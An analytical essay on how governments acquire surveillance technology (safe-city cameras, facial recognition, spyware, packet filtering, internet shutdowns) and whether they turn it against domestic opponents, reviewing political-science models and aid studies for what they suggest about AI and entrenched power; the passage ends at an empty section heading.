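# Surveillance Technology and Incumbent Power: What Its Spread Suggests About AI

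## The question, the technologies and how governments get them

Surveillance technology is the equipment and software that states use to watch, identify or listen in on people. Since about 2010, governments of every political type have bought a great deal of it, such as street cameras with facial recognition, programs that break into phones and equipment that filters internet traffic. They usually give terrorism or serious crime as the reason. Most of them also have political opponents, and the cameras can identify a party organiser as well as they can a bomber.

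When a state acquires surveillance capability to fight terrorism or crime, does it tend to use that capability against its domestic opponents? And does doing so help the incumbent, meaning whoever now holds power, elected or not, stay in power? An incumbent has become entrenched when the chance of being removed by an election, a protest, a court or a rival falls and stays low.

The answer matters especially to people who worry about advanced AI. One of their fears is that AI will let a small group gain far more control over a society than anyone has had before. States have already had years to use surveillance tools, some of which run on AI, so we can see what they do with a new power of this sort.

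### What the technologies do

A safe city system is a package of street cameras, police communications and a command centre where officers watch the feeds. In *Safety and regulating risks* (2023), Tony Roberts of Britain's Institute of Development Studies describes Ghana's system. The second phase of the project called for 8,400 cameras, on top of 800 in the first. The wider project included 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a bigger data centre with a backup, and software that analyses the video. The software lets an officer look up where a given car or face has been without somebody having to watch the footage.

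Facial recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for faces in a database. It returns likely matches with scores, and the operator decides how high a score must be to count. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes this kind of identification from verification, the one-to-one check that a passport gate makes. It also distinguishes "real-time" identification, with no significant delay between capturing a face and naming it, from identification afterwards. Police can use live scanning to learn that an organiser is on the way to a protest, and a later search to identify protesters who have already gone home.

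Live scanning can produce mostly false alerts even when the software rarely makes mistakes, because few people in a crowd are wanted. Suppose the software wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, and a crowd of 100,000 contains ten wanted people. The police get about 100 false alerts and at best ten true ones, so roughly ten alerts in every eleven are wrong. Street results can therefore look far worse than laboratory results. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, cites US government tests in which the failure rate for searching a database fell from 4% to 0.2% between 2014 and 2018, and an independent report that put the error rate of the London police's system at 81%. He blames the gap on conditions such as bad weather and fuzzy images.

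Facial recognition works at a distance, while other biometrics, such as fingerprints, iris scans and DNA, generally require the person to be present or to have left a trace. Most states also already hold a large collection of face photographs in passport, identity-card or driving-licence files. Feldstein notes that US federal agencies searched millions of state driving-licence photographs without consent. This is function creep, the gradual expansion of a system's uses beyond those anyone approved.

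Spyware targets one person at a time. Once secretly installed on a phone or computer, it lets the operator read messages, copy files and track the owner's movements. Encryption in transit offers little protection because spyware reads messages on the device itself. The United Nations human rights office describes spyware as a tool for targeted and covert surveillance whose purported purpose is fighting terrorism and crime. Police can also seize a phone and connect it to a device that extracts its contents. According to Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), these include photographs, contacts, social media accounts, and sometimes deleted files and a record of where pictures were taken. The owner usually knows about a seizure, and the copy shows only past activity, whereas spyware keeps collecting data. Extracted data can also mislead, since a second-hand or shared phone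 may contain someone else's data.

Equipment installed at an internet provider can monitor all its users' traffic. Data crosses the internet in packets, and ordinary routing reads only the address on each one. Deep packet inspection examines more of the packet, which lets an operator see which websites or addresses users are connecting to, as the Jamestown Foundation explains in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Even when messages are encrypted, a government can learn who uses which service and when, and can block the service. Pakistan has a national filter of this type, the Web Monitoring System, and a Lawful Intercept Management System for intercepting communications, both described in Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). IMSI catchers, which reach more than a single phone but less than a national network, imitate a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect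 and reveal their identities. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) groups them with bulk interception, the mass copying of communications.

Unlike all of these, an internet shutdown gives the government no information. The KeepItOn coalition, which campaigns against shutdowns, defines one as a deliberate disruption that makes communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place, and the Internet Society uses this definition in *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). A shutdown may affect a whole country, a single district or one messaging platform, and severely slowing a connection also counts. Shutdowns are useful to governments because they stop people from doing things like agreeing on a meeting point or sending out a video. But they also deprive the security services of information, since people who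 are offline produce no traffic to read. Filtering equipment reduces this trade-off. Governments that bought it from the Chinese company Geedge Networks use it for both surveillance and targeted shutdowns, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*.

Only some of these technologies use AI. Facial recognition, number-plate reading and automatic video analysis do, as does much of what Feldstein calls smart policing, in which an algorithm uses arrest records, locations and other data to predict crime or pick out people for attention. Phone taps and ordinary cameras watched by officers do not. Spyware gets in through flaws in other software and doesn't need AI, though a security service with thousands of hours of recordings would have good reason to sort them with AI. Most filtering follows fixed rules about addresses and types of traffic, but this is changing.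 Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, notes that Geedge's main product includes machine-learning classifiers that sort internet traffic. Shutdowns don't need AI, because a government can order phone companies to carry them out.

Feldstein makes the same divisions, putting AI surveillance in one group and spyware and packet inspection in another, and treating shutdowns as a separate technique. All of them fall under digital repression, the use of digital surveillance, censorship, shutdowns or arrests for online speech to make opposition harder or riskier. But a study of shutdowns is at best indirect evidence about AI.

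### How governments get them

The simplest way for governments to get surveillance technology is to buy it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The supply chains can cross several countries. Amnesty International traced Pakistan's filter first to Sandvine, a Canadian company, and then to Geedge, with components from the American firm Niagara Networks and the French firm Thales. Pakistan's interception system used German technology that arrived through an Emirati company. An export control in any one of those countries would have covered only part of the technology.

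Safe city systems cost more than many governments can fund themselves, so they borrow. A soft loan has easier terms than the market offers and usually comes with a condition on what the borrower buys. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical case in which China Eximbank, a state lender, offers $250 million, and the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services, all of them Chinese companies. The second phase of Ghana's system drew $200 million from the same bank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana, so one project can mix state and commercial credit. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have got the technology without such loans.

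Security aid is equipment, software or training that one government gives to another's police, army or intelligence service at little or no cost. Donors often justify it as a way to fight terrorism. A counterterrorism-justified transfer is a gift, or a purchase from abroad, for which fighting terrorism is a main justification.

Both aid and sales come with training, because a command centre is of little use to a police force that cannot run it. ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command, quotes a description of China's offer as a complete package of loans, infrastructure, training and technical help. Feldstein writes that Huawei gives continuing support in setting up, operating and managing its systems. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the video surveillance there, after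 which Uganda agreed to buy a similar system. The Jamestown Foundation points out that Geedge can also send new features to foreign clients after delivery as software updates, so a government may end up with abilities it did not ask for in the contract.

The last channel is data sharing, which requires no transfer of equipment. Through Eurosur, a European border surveillance framework, member states can share surveillance data and border patrol reports in real time. Immigration lawyers and advocates surveyed by Privacy International raised a related concern that data from migrants' phones could be passed to the EU border agency Frontex or to national intelligence services. A state that joins such an arrangement gains information about people it did not monitor itself.

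How a surveillance tool is supplied affects which governments get it. A cash sale depends on what the buyer wants and can afford, but a lender or donor has its own reasons and may equip a government that would never have made cameras its top priority.

### From buying a tool to keeping power

The argument that surveillance technology entrenches rulers, and that more capable AI would do so to a greater degree, has four links.

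Acquisition is the claim that governments obtain the tools, in particular governments with a motive to misuse them. Contracts, company announcements and leaked documents can establish it. Diversion is the use of a tool against opposition politicians, journalists, activists or protesters when the government gave some other purpose for acquiring it. Evidence of diversion comes from traces on hacked phones, court files, and the testimony of officers or the people they arrested. The effect on the incumbent's hold on power is a claim about what would have happened without the tools. Testing it requires comparing how elections, protests and coups turned out in places with the tools and in similar places without them. Extension is the claim that whatever holds for cameras and spyware will also hold for AI systems that can do much more. Past events cannot prove this directly, because it depends on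 how closely the new systems resemble the old in the respects that mattered.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A government can buy 8,000 cameras and use them for traffic. It can put spyware on the opposition leader's phone and still lose the election, perhaps because the spying was exposed, or win for unrelated reasons, such as a loyal army or a good harvest. A later link can also hold without an earlier one. If cameras reduce street robbery, voters may re-elect the mayor without any diversion, and cameras that have never been misused may still keep people away from a march.

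Diversion is also hard to identify because it depends on the purpose that a government declared. Feldstein found Huawei marketing safe cities as protection against "extremism" in the Middle East and as a means of reducing crime in Latin America, which suggests that some declared purposes come from vendors' marketing. A government may also call its opponents terrorists, so that surveillance of a banned party fits the declared purpose on paper. It is therefore more sensible to judge diversion by who the targets were and what they had done than by the official label.

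### The selection problem

Imagine two countries, Ostra and Velden. Ostra's government arrests 200 opposition activists a year and expects a difficult election. It buys a safe city system. Velden's government arrests ten a year and buys nothing. The next year Ostra arrests 300 activists and Velden again arrests ten.

Comparing Ostra with the non-buyer suggests that the cameras led to 290 arrests, while comparing it with its own previous year suggests 100. But if Ostra's interior minister had already ordered a crackdown for election year, and the police would have made 280 arrests without cameras, using informers and notebooks, then the cameras added 20. Nobody can observe the 280, because Ostra did have cameras that year.

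Governments already inclined to repress may be the ones that buy the tools, so repression that follows a purchase may not be caused by it. This selection problem can also hide the tools' benefits to rulers. If insecure rulers are the most likely to buy, buyers will lose power more often than non-buyers, and the tools will look useless even if they kept those rulers in power longer. Arrest counts can also mislead, because police with good cameras might arrest 50 organisers where they would once have arrested 300 marchers, and a researcher counting arrests would interpret the drop as less repression.

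Researchers usually address this by looking for a factor unrelated to local politics that gave some countries the tools and not others, such as a change in a foreign lender's budget. When they cannot find one, they match buyers with similar non-buyers and check that both groups followed the same trend before the purchase. This helps only with differences they can measure, which rarely include a minister's private intentions.

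### Why documented abuses do not give a rate

Investigators have documented many cases in which governments turned these tools on critics. These cases alone do not show that governments usually do so, because the rate also depends on how many governments bought the tools. If 30 governments abused them, the rate would be 75% among 40 buyers but 10% among 300 local and national buyers.

Both the number of abuses and the total number of uses are uncertain. Discovering spyware abuse takes a suspicious victim and a laboratory able to examine the phone. The SHARE Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, says its research on spyware had to rely on the limited information that became public after abuses were discovered. Successful, lawful operations against real terrorists seldom become public this way, and neither do abuses that nobody noticed. Known cases therefore overrepresent abuse relative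 to lawful use, but understate the total number of abuses.

The denominator is hidden too. The Institute of Development Studies looked for public figures on smart city spending in eleven African countries and found none for two and incomplete accounts for the other nine, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Britain's earlier estimate that more than 80 countries had bought spyware drew partly on classified intelligence, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

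Even a good count of buyers may be the wrong one for calculating a rate of abuse. Feldstein's index, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries in 2019, covers safe cities, facial recognition and smart policing, so dividing the number of spyware scandals by 75 would mix two different technologies. The index also deliberately recorded only whether a tool was present, not whether its use was lawful. Abuse can be measured by country or by target, with very different results. If a government hacked 1,000 phones and five belonged to journalists, a count of countries would list it as an abuser, while a count of targets would put its rate of abuse at half of one percent.

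Shutdowns present a different difficulty. They are more visible, though the Internet Society warns that deliberate cuts are increasingly hard to tell from infrastructure failures, and Rosson and Anthonio (2026) say in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* that their count for the KeepItOn coalition may miss unreported cases and will probably change as information arrives. But a tally of shutdowns leaves out the times when a government could have cut the internet and didn't. Almost any state that licenses its phone companies has the means. Estimating how often governments respond to a challenge with a shutdown would also require a record of the elections and protests during which the network stayed on.

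## Why a government might turn these tools on its opponents

Because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often governments abuse surveillance technology, it helps to ask what they would have reason to do with it. Political scientists' answers differ on which governments buy the technology, when they buy it and what they do next, so evidence can count against some of them.

### The ruler's information problem

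In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu condemned unrest in another city from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had gathered the crowd, and he seems to have expected cheers. People jeered instead, and he was executed four days later.

People who fear their government hide what they think of it, so a ruler cannot tell supporters from opponents who are pretending. This is the "dictator's dilemma". The economist Ronald Wintrobe concluded that dictators know less and have more to fear as they become more powerful.

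Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* to check whether the conclusion follows. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. If he is popular, the public shows support. If he is unpopular, frightened people still show support with probability q, which is higher in more repressive regimes. If the chance that he is popular is p beforehand, a show of support raises it to p / (p + (1 − p)q). Suppose p is 30%. In a mild regime, where q is 10%, a show of support raises the chance to 81%. In a harsh regime, where q is 90%, it raises the chance only to 32%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

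The opposition also has to judge whether the crowd's cheering is sincere. Under a mild regime, it believes the cheering and stays at home. Under a harsh one, it has doubts, and the ruler must either pay to mobilise his security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or risk being overthrown. But harshness also makes mobilising cheaper, because the police are already on the payroll. The most repressive rulers therefore mobilise every time and survive. Moderately repressive rulers are in the most danger, because they gamble that the cheering is sincere. Wintrobe was right that repression leaves a ruler ignorant of his true support, but this ignorance doesn't always make him less secure.

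This model shows why a ruler would want surveillance, even though surveillance isn't part of it. A tapped phone picks up complaints that people make to friends but would never make in public.

### Xu's model of targeted repression

A government may know that a region is unhappy without knowing which people there would organise a march. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance solves this problem and that ordinary citizens are worse off as a result.

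Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are few and start protests, and moderates, who are many and supply the numbers. A successful protest needs both, so a ruler can prevent it by stopping either group. He can use repression or co-optation, which means buying support with benefits, and he can aim either one at chosen individuals or at everybody. Mass repression damages the economy and provokes a backlash. Paying off individual radicals is expensive, and they may protest anyway. The practical options are therefore to jail the radicals or to provide public goods, such as welfare, to everybody so that the moderates stay at home. Jailing the radicals is cheaper, but the police have to know who they are.

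Xu makes the argument in words, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a county has 500,000 residents, of whom 100 are radicals. Enough welfare to satisfy the moderates costs 20 million a year, and each arrest costs 10,000. If police rely on informers and only one in 50 arrests catches a radical, jailing all 100 takes 5,000 arrests and costs 50 million, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance raises the rate to one in two, jailing them takes 200 arrests and costs 2 million. The government switches from welfare to arrests once the rate is better than one in 20, and people who never opposed it lose benefits too.

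So when surveillance improves, we should expect targeted repression to rise and universal benefits to fall. Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, to which the government later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, and those that finished the first phase early went on to spend between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. Counties in the camera programme detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system. This counts against the idea that officials use surveillance mainly to learn what people want, since they would then have spent more on welfare where unrest was likely.

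The test has some weak points. A county with an ambitious police chief might both finish the system early and spend more on police, although Xu found similar trends in the two groups beforehand. The difference in prisoners had also disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents or people may have learned to hide.

The theory covers stable dictatorships without large income from natural resources. An oil state might afford both welfare and arrests, and a regime near collapse may attack crowds instead. Xu does not model the decision to buy surveillance tools, although he suggests that a downturn, a war or growing unrest could prompt it.

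Even within those limits, the result depends on surveillance continuing to reveal what people think. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh speaking out against the risk of punishment, and finds that more surveillance produces more self-censorship. As an example, it cites the fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after the June 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. If people also censor themselves in private messages, the ruler again doesn't know what they think. Xu recognises this danger but thinks governments can limit it by keeping arrests quiet.

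False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a search for dissidents involves the same arithmetic as live facial recognition in a crowd. In the invented county, software that is right about 99% of people would flag 99 of the 100 radicals and about 5,000 others. That is one radical in 51 people, no better than the informers and well short of the one in 20 at which arrests become the cheaper option. Police could run a second check before arresting anyone. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 98 radicals and about 50 others. But someone would have to check about 5,000 people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the human reviewers to become a bottleneck. They think AI is much better at confirming a known suspect's identity than at finding unknown suspects.

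Surveillance may also create opponents. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, shows in a model that surveillance can frighten citizens but can also encourage dissent when they have access to public information. Krakowski (2022), in *State Surveillance Can Strengthen Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes*, likewise argues that being watched can drive people to protest. It would count against Xu's theory if arrests did not rise, or if protests grew, after governments acquired better surveillance.

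### Controlling the security forces

Rulers also have reason to fear the people who carry out repression, because soldiers with the resources to crush the opposition can use them to turn on the regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik calls this a moral hazard. His *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) compares Tunisia with Egypt. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and relied on the police. When an uprising overwhelmed the police, the army chief refused to help and Ben Ali fled. Egypt's army had been a pillar of the regime since 1952, and after the uprising there it was strong enough to bargain over its own future.

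How much a ruler gives his soldiers depends on how much he needs them. If the threat of mass unrest is small, he can keep them weak. If it is very large, he has to accept their demands, as Cuban governments did in the 1930s. Between those extremes, each side tests how far the other will go, and a miscalculation can end in a coup. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, predicts that military interventions are most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat and finds support for this in data on such interventions.

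Surveillance technology looks like a way to avoid the bargain. Xu notes that digital systems need fewer human agents who could threaten the ruler, and that a government that stops protests early has less need of soldiers. Stopping protests early also avoids the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), from the United States Institute of Peace, adds that these technologies give protesters fewer chances to win over regime loyalists.

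Someone still has to run a surveillance system, and an intelligence chief who can read the opposition leader's messages can probably read those of the president's family. A small staff with access to everything may be more dangerous to a ruler than thousands of informers who each know one street.

A security service may also steal part of its budget, as in the model in Dragu and Gieczewski's *Strength in Numbers?* (2024), where the service divides its money between protecting the ruler and enriching itself. The less its wealth depends on the ruler's survival, the more money he has to give it and the less protection he gets. The paper cites the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which grew throughout the 1980s, yet in October 1989 its local offices ignored an order to begin mass arrests. *Preventive Repression* (2018) reaches a related result: rulers are more likely to survive when their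 agents can seek only political influence than when those agents can also profit from corruption. A large surveillance budget is therefore poor evidence that a ruler is secure.

It is unclear how much threats from inside the regime still matter. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that almost half of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu) counts changes of regime, which are rarer than changes of leader. Coups accounted for 33% of these in authoritarian states from 1946 to 2000, and 9% from 2001 to 2017. That decline gives rulers more reason to use these tools against popular opposition. Rulers who still fear their own officers can be expected to buy surveillance tools after a coup attempt, divide the system between rival agencies, and spy on ministers and generals as well as activists. Lists of spyware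 targets with no insiders on them would be evidence against the theory that rulers use these tools to guard against insiders.

### How a counterterrorism purpose widens

Function creep can happen even if the ruler never planned to spy on opponents. Once a government has paid for a system, each additional use costs very little, and officials with other problems ask for access. The system's original purpose, such as counterterrorism, does little to stop them.

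One reason is that states have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. Ní Aoláin (2023), writing as the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, argues in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* that states define the term to suit their own interests, which makes abuse inherent in counterterrorism. Agencies also describe the people they consider risky in vague terms, often with little evidence, and operations then expand past their original limits.

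Secrecy makes this harder to stop, because courts cannot forbid uses they don't know about. Ní Aoláin calls data-sharing between states a "black box" because outsiders rarely learn which biometric data governments exchange or on what terms. Legal exemptions also remove some uses from ordinary oversight. She objected, for example, to the exclusion of national security from the EU's draft AI Act.

Her clearest example concerns borders. In 2017 the UN Security Council, worried about foreign fighters leaving Iraq and Syria, required states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. She writes that the mandate covers everyone who crosses a border, and that governments now use the data to control migration. Governments can also repurpose systems that have no link to terrorism. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that during a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, without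 needing any new equipment, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

Ní Aoláin concludes that promises of limited use rarely hold, but her evidence is a collection of failures, which doesn't show how often such promises fail. The theory of function creep predicts that uses will widen in democracies too, in small steps, and more slowly where the law lists permitted uses and an outside body inspects the records. If systems under weak laws generally kept to their original purpose, the theory would be wrong.

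### The case that misuse is the exception

Most of this equipment has ordinary uses. A phone network supports businesses, and a camera that can follow an activist can also find a stolen car. A government might buy the equipment for these purposes and keep using it for them.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) argues that elected leaders have a stronger incentive to deliver growth and public services, whereas autocrats mainly fear collective action. In democracies, legislatures, courts and the press can expose or punish misuse, and citizens may mobilise to defend these institutions when they weaken. It also finds that Huawei's sales followed market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid, but not regime type. This is hard to reconcile with the view that governments buy the technology mainly to repress.

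But a government can buy a network to provide cheap phone calls and discover its other uses later. Carter and Carter themselves estimate that digital repression rose after Huawei transfers in autocracies, though not in democracies. Voters and courts can also restrain a government only if they find out what it is doing, which is much harder with spyware than with street cameras. Some elected governments want these tools to weaken the institutions that restrain them.

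The optimistic case also relies on opponents using technology, since phones and social media make protests easier to organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models the use of technology by both sides. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventing opposition, and the opposition chooses how much to put into organising. The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds. In the model, better technology makes both tasks easier.

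In this model, prevention always increases as technology improves. This holds even when the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble and acts first. The government's chance of falling can go up or down. Suppose each side's effort equals its chance of success, and the cost of that effort is its square divided by twice the level of technology. At technology levels of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the government's chance of falling is 22%, 32%, 25% and 8%, so better technology helps the opposition at first and the government later.

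More surveillance and censorship after a purchase would therefore fit both Xu's theory and this one, and would not show that the ruler had become safer. Counting protests would also mislead, because it leaves out movements the government stopped before anyone saw them.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Who buys | When they buy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's targeted repression | Stable dictatorships that cannot easily afford to buy support | When unrest threatens or money is short | More arrests of organisers, slower growth in public benefits |
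| Svolik's control problem | Rulers who distrust their own forces | After a coup attempt or a purge | Rival agencies share the system, and insiders become targets |
| Function creep | Any government, including democracies | After an attack, or when counterterrorism money is available | Uses widen in small steps, fastest where oversight is weak |
| Dual use with accountability | Large or growing markets, whatever the regime | When networks need building or crime is a concern | Better services and policing, with little misuse where courts and voters can punish it |
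| Technology that helps both sides | Governments whose opponents are getting better at organising | As tools for control and protest get cheaper | More preventive repression, with the ruler's chance of survival rising or falling |

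## What happens to aid and technology given for counterterrorism

The theory of function creep predicts that tools governments acquired to fight terrorism should by now have other uses. Ní Aoláin concludes from three trends that limits on such tools "rarely hold." Governments cite terrorism to justify high-risk technology and exempt it from ordinary regulation. States and international bodies develop the technology and pass it on without serious human rights analysis. Tools that governments introduce for exceptional situations end up in everyday use.

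Drones are one of Ní Aoláin's examples of the last trend. Armed forces used them in wars and to kill suspected terrorists abroad. In 2016 American regulators opened domestic airspace to them, and police use then grew quickly. Ní Aoláin cites counts of more than 1,000 police departments in the United States and at least 40 forces in Britain that use drones, and she objects to their use to watch protests. But the counts would include a force that used its drone only to search for missing walkers, so they measure spread much better than misuse.

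### Border data, Afghanistan and Xinjiang

In 2017, Security Council resolution 2396 required states to collect biometric data, including fingerprints, photographs and facial recognition data. It binds every state because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Ní Aoláin accepts that the concern about foreign fighters was serious, since intelligence services had reported that possibly hundreds were on the move. But she notes that nobody has accurate global figures on how many such fighters cross borders, although states still cite them to justify the collection.

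The UN also gives states software called goTravel for collecting and analysing the records of all air passengers. States can keep these records long enough to trace a person's movements over time, and can share them with governments that respect human rights less. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* similarly criticises resolution 2396 and several other agreements, which can give repressive governments access to sensitive information. Exiles might therefore have reason to worry even after they have left the country.

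Using border data for migration control is function creep, but Ní Aoláin gives no example of a government using the data against its domestic opposition, so the case is weak evidence of diversion.

In Afghanistan the problem was loss of control over biometric data that foreign forces had collected on the population. After they withdrew in August 2021, the Taliban gained access to devices that American troops had left behind, and through them to a large amount of personal data. Ní Aoláin doesn't report what the Taliban did with it. A promise about use could not have prevented this, because a government that keeps its promises about a database can still lose the country, and the database with it. The case is also weak evidence against the idea that such tools entrench whoever holds them, because the government the Americans were defending fell anyway.

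Reports that Ní Aoláin cites describe mass collection of DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types by the authorities in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, while they applied China's Counter-Terrorism Law. UN experts and the UN's committee on racial discrimination have both raised concerns. China did this without a foreign donor, and it is hard to say that officials broke a limit, because a state that treats a whole population as a terrorism risk can call the collection counterterrorism. Judged by who the targets were and what they had done, this is the most serious of these cases.

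The three cases went wrong in different ways. In one, the mandate was too broad from the beginning; in another, equipment fell into other hands; and in the third, the law covered almost anyone. These cases don't show how often such failures occur, because Ní Aoláin's job was to examine violations, and a state that kept to its word was unlikely to appear in her review. She acknowledges that surveillance tools can help to disrupt terrorist violence.

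Resolution 2396 would be a good starting point for a count because it gave every state the same duty at the same time. A researcher could pick 40 states at random and find out which agencies now search the border data, and for what purposes.

### Repression after civil wars

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem by including aid recipients whether or not anyone has complained about them. But they mostly count weapons, training and money, so they apply to surveillance only by analogy.

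Sullivan, Blanken and Rice (2020), in *Arming the Peace*, studied the ten years after each of 171 internal conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012. They expected military aid to increase repression for two reasons. A ruler who gets weapons from abroad depends less on taxes, so he has less reason to please taxpayers and loses less by using repression. He can also pass the aid to his officers, which wins their loyalty and makes the army stronger relative to the courts and parliament.

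The measure of repression combines several sources on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment into one score. Scores ranged from −2.85 for the worst year in the data to 1.58 for the best. Countries that had received military aid in the previous two years scored 0.23 points lower than otherwise similar countries. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and roughly three times the effect of losing one point on a seven-point scale of limits on the head of government. A tenfold increase in imports of weapons that an army can use at home, such as armoured vehicles and aircraft, was associated with a further fall of about 0.18. Development aid was associated with better scores.

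A government that plans a crackdown may order armoured vehicles for it, so the study also looked at imports of ships, satellites, air-defence systems and anti-submarine weapons, which are of little use against a protest. Governments tend to buy both kinds of weapon together to keep their forces balanced, so imports of ships partly predict imports of armoured vehicles, and this predicted part should be unrelated to plans for repression. It was also associated with more repression, by nearly the same amount as actual imports.

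This method works only if buying ships has no other connection with repression. But governments also buy such weapons because of corruption, military greed and prestige, as *Arming the Peace* notes. An army with enough influence to get a prestigious warship may also have enough to get its critics arrested, and then ships would predict repression even if armoured vehicles had no effect on it. The method also covers only arms imports. The result for military aid relies on comparing similar countries, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers measured the change in each country's score between the first and sixth years of peace. The result for arms passed that check.

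Military aid and arms had the same bad effect whether the head of government faced strong or weak institutional limits. This fits poorly with the theory that accountable governments do not misuse what they are given.

Aid does not always end this way. After the Korean War, the United States equipped South Korean security forces that went on to torture people, carry out mass killings and spy on people illegally. Repression lasted almost four decades, until mass protests forced the government to allow direct presidential elections. In El Salvador, the United States armed an abusive government throughout a civil war, but in late 1991 it pushed that government to disband two of its worst forces. American military aid continued after the peace, at about $4 million a year, yet the new police were more humane, and officers accused of torture faced prosecution. Murders doubled, however, so ordinary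 people weren't much safer. American demands seem to have made a difference, but two countries are too few to be sure.

Probably the most direct evidence of misuse comes from Colombia. *Arming the Peace* describes research by Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu on army brigades there that received American aid and passed some of the weapons and ammunition to pro-government paramilitaries. Homicides and political assassinations by these groups rose as a result. Here we know how the aid led to the killings, which we can only guess at from comparisons between countries.

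### Rulers who need the terrorists

Counterterrorism aid gives some rulers a reason not to defeat terrorism. *Of terrorism and revenue* (Boutton 2019) examines personalist regimes, where one man and his circle hold power rather than a party or an army. These rulers need outside money to pay off rivals. If they receive it because their country has terrorists, it may stop when the terrorists are gone. Boutton therefore expects them to behave like racketeers, charging for protection against a threat they keep alive. Using data on regime types, attacks and how long terrorist groups last, he found that American aid significantly increased terrorist activity in personalist regimes.

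Boutton's main example in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* is Yemen under President Ali Abdullah Saleh. The United States reduced its aid in 2005, and Saleh probably learned that without al-Qaeda, Yemen was just another poor country to Washington. Members of al-Qaeda then escaped from prison in mysterious circumstances, and Saleh made amnesty deals with their leaders. After the group tried to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official said, "In retrospect, the planned attacks were a blessing for us." Boutton thinks Saleh wanted the aid to protect himself from political and tribal enemies. The evidence about Saleh's motives is circumstantial, but the official's remark is at least consistent with Boutton's view.

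Boutton found a similar pattern in recipients with a foreign rival, such as Pakistan with India. He contrasted these countries with Indonesia, where the United States helped create an elite counterterrorism force after the 2002 Bali bombing and the democratic government almost eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism. He was also hopeful about Kenya and Nigeria, whose leaders need votes and lose them when attacks continue.

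If this is right, a ruler can divert aid by spending the money on his own survival, without anyone using a counterterrorism tool against a dissident. A later paper, *Military Aid, Regime Vulnerability and the Escalation of Political Violence* (Boutton 2021), connects this more closely with repression. An insecure leader who shuts rivals out of power often provokes violence, and he is more willing to take that risk if he expects foreign military aid to help him deal with the consequences.

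Causation could also run the other way, because donors send money to places where terrorism is getting worse. Boutton and David Carter found that attacks on American interests strongly predict how much American aid a country gets. A study by Ruixing Cao, reported in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, found that domestic attacks significantly influenced where American defence spending abroad went. If donors respond to attacks this way, aid and terrorism would rise together even if every recipient were honest. The racketeer theory, unlike reverse causation alone, explains why the link should be especially strong in personalist regimes.

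*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) offers another explanation for disappointing results. It models counterterrorism aid as a kind of insurance that steadies the recipient's income, with the result that more aid goes with less security cooperation. In the model, efficient cooperation between two countries with conflicting interests involves the recipient diverting some of the aid, which the donor may knowingly tolerate. Evidence that a recipient spent counterterrorism money elsewhere therefore does not show that it cheated the donor, let alone that the money funded repression.

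### Lethal and nonlethal aid

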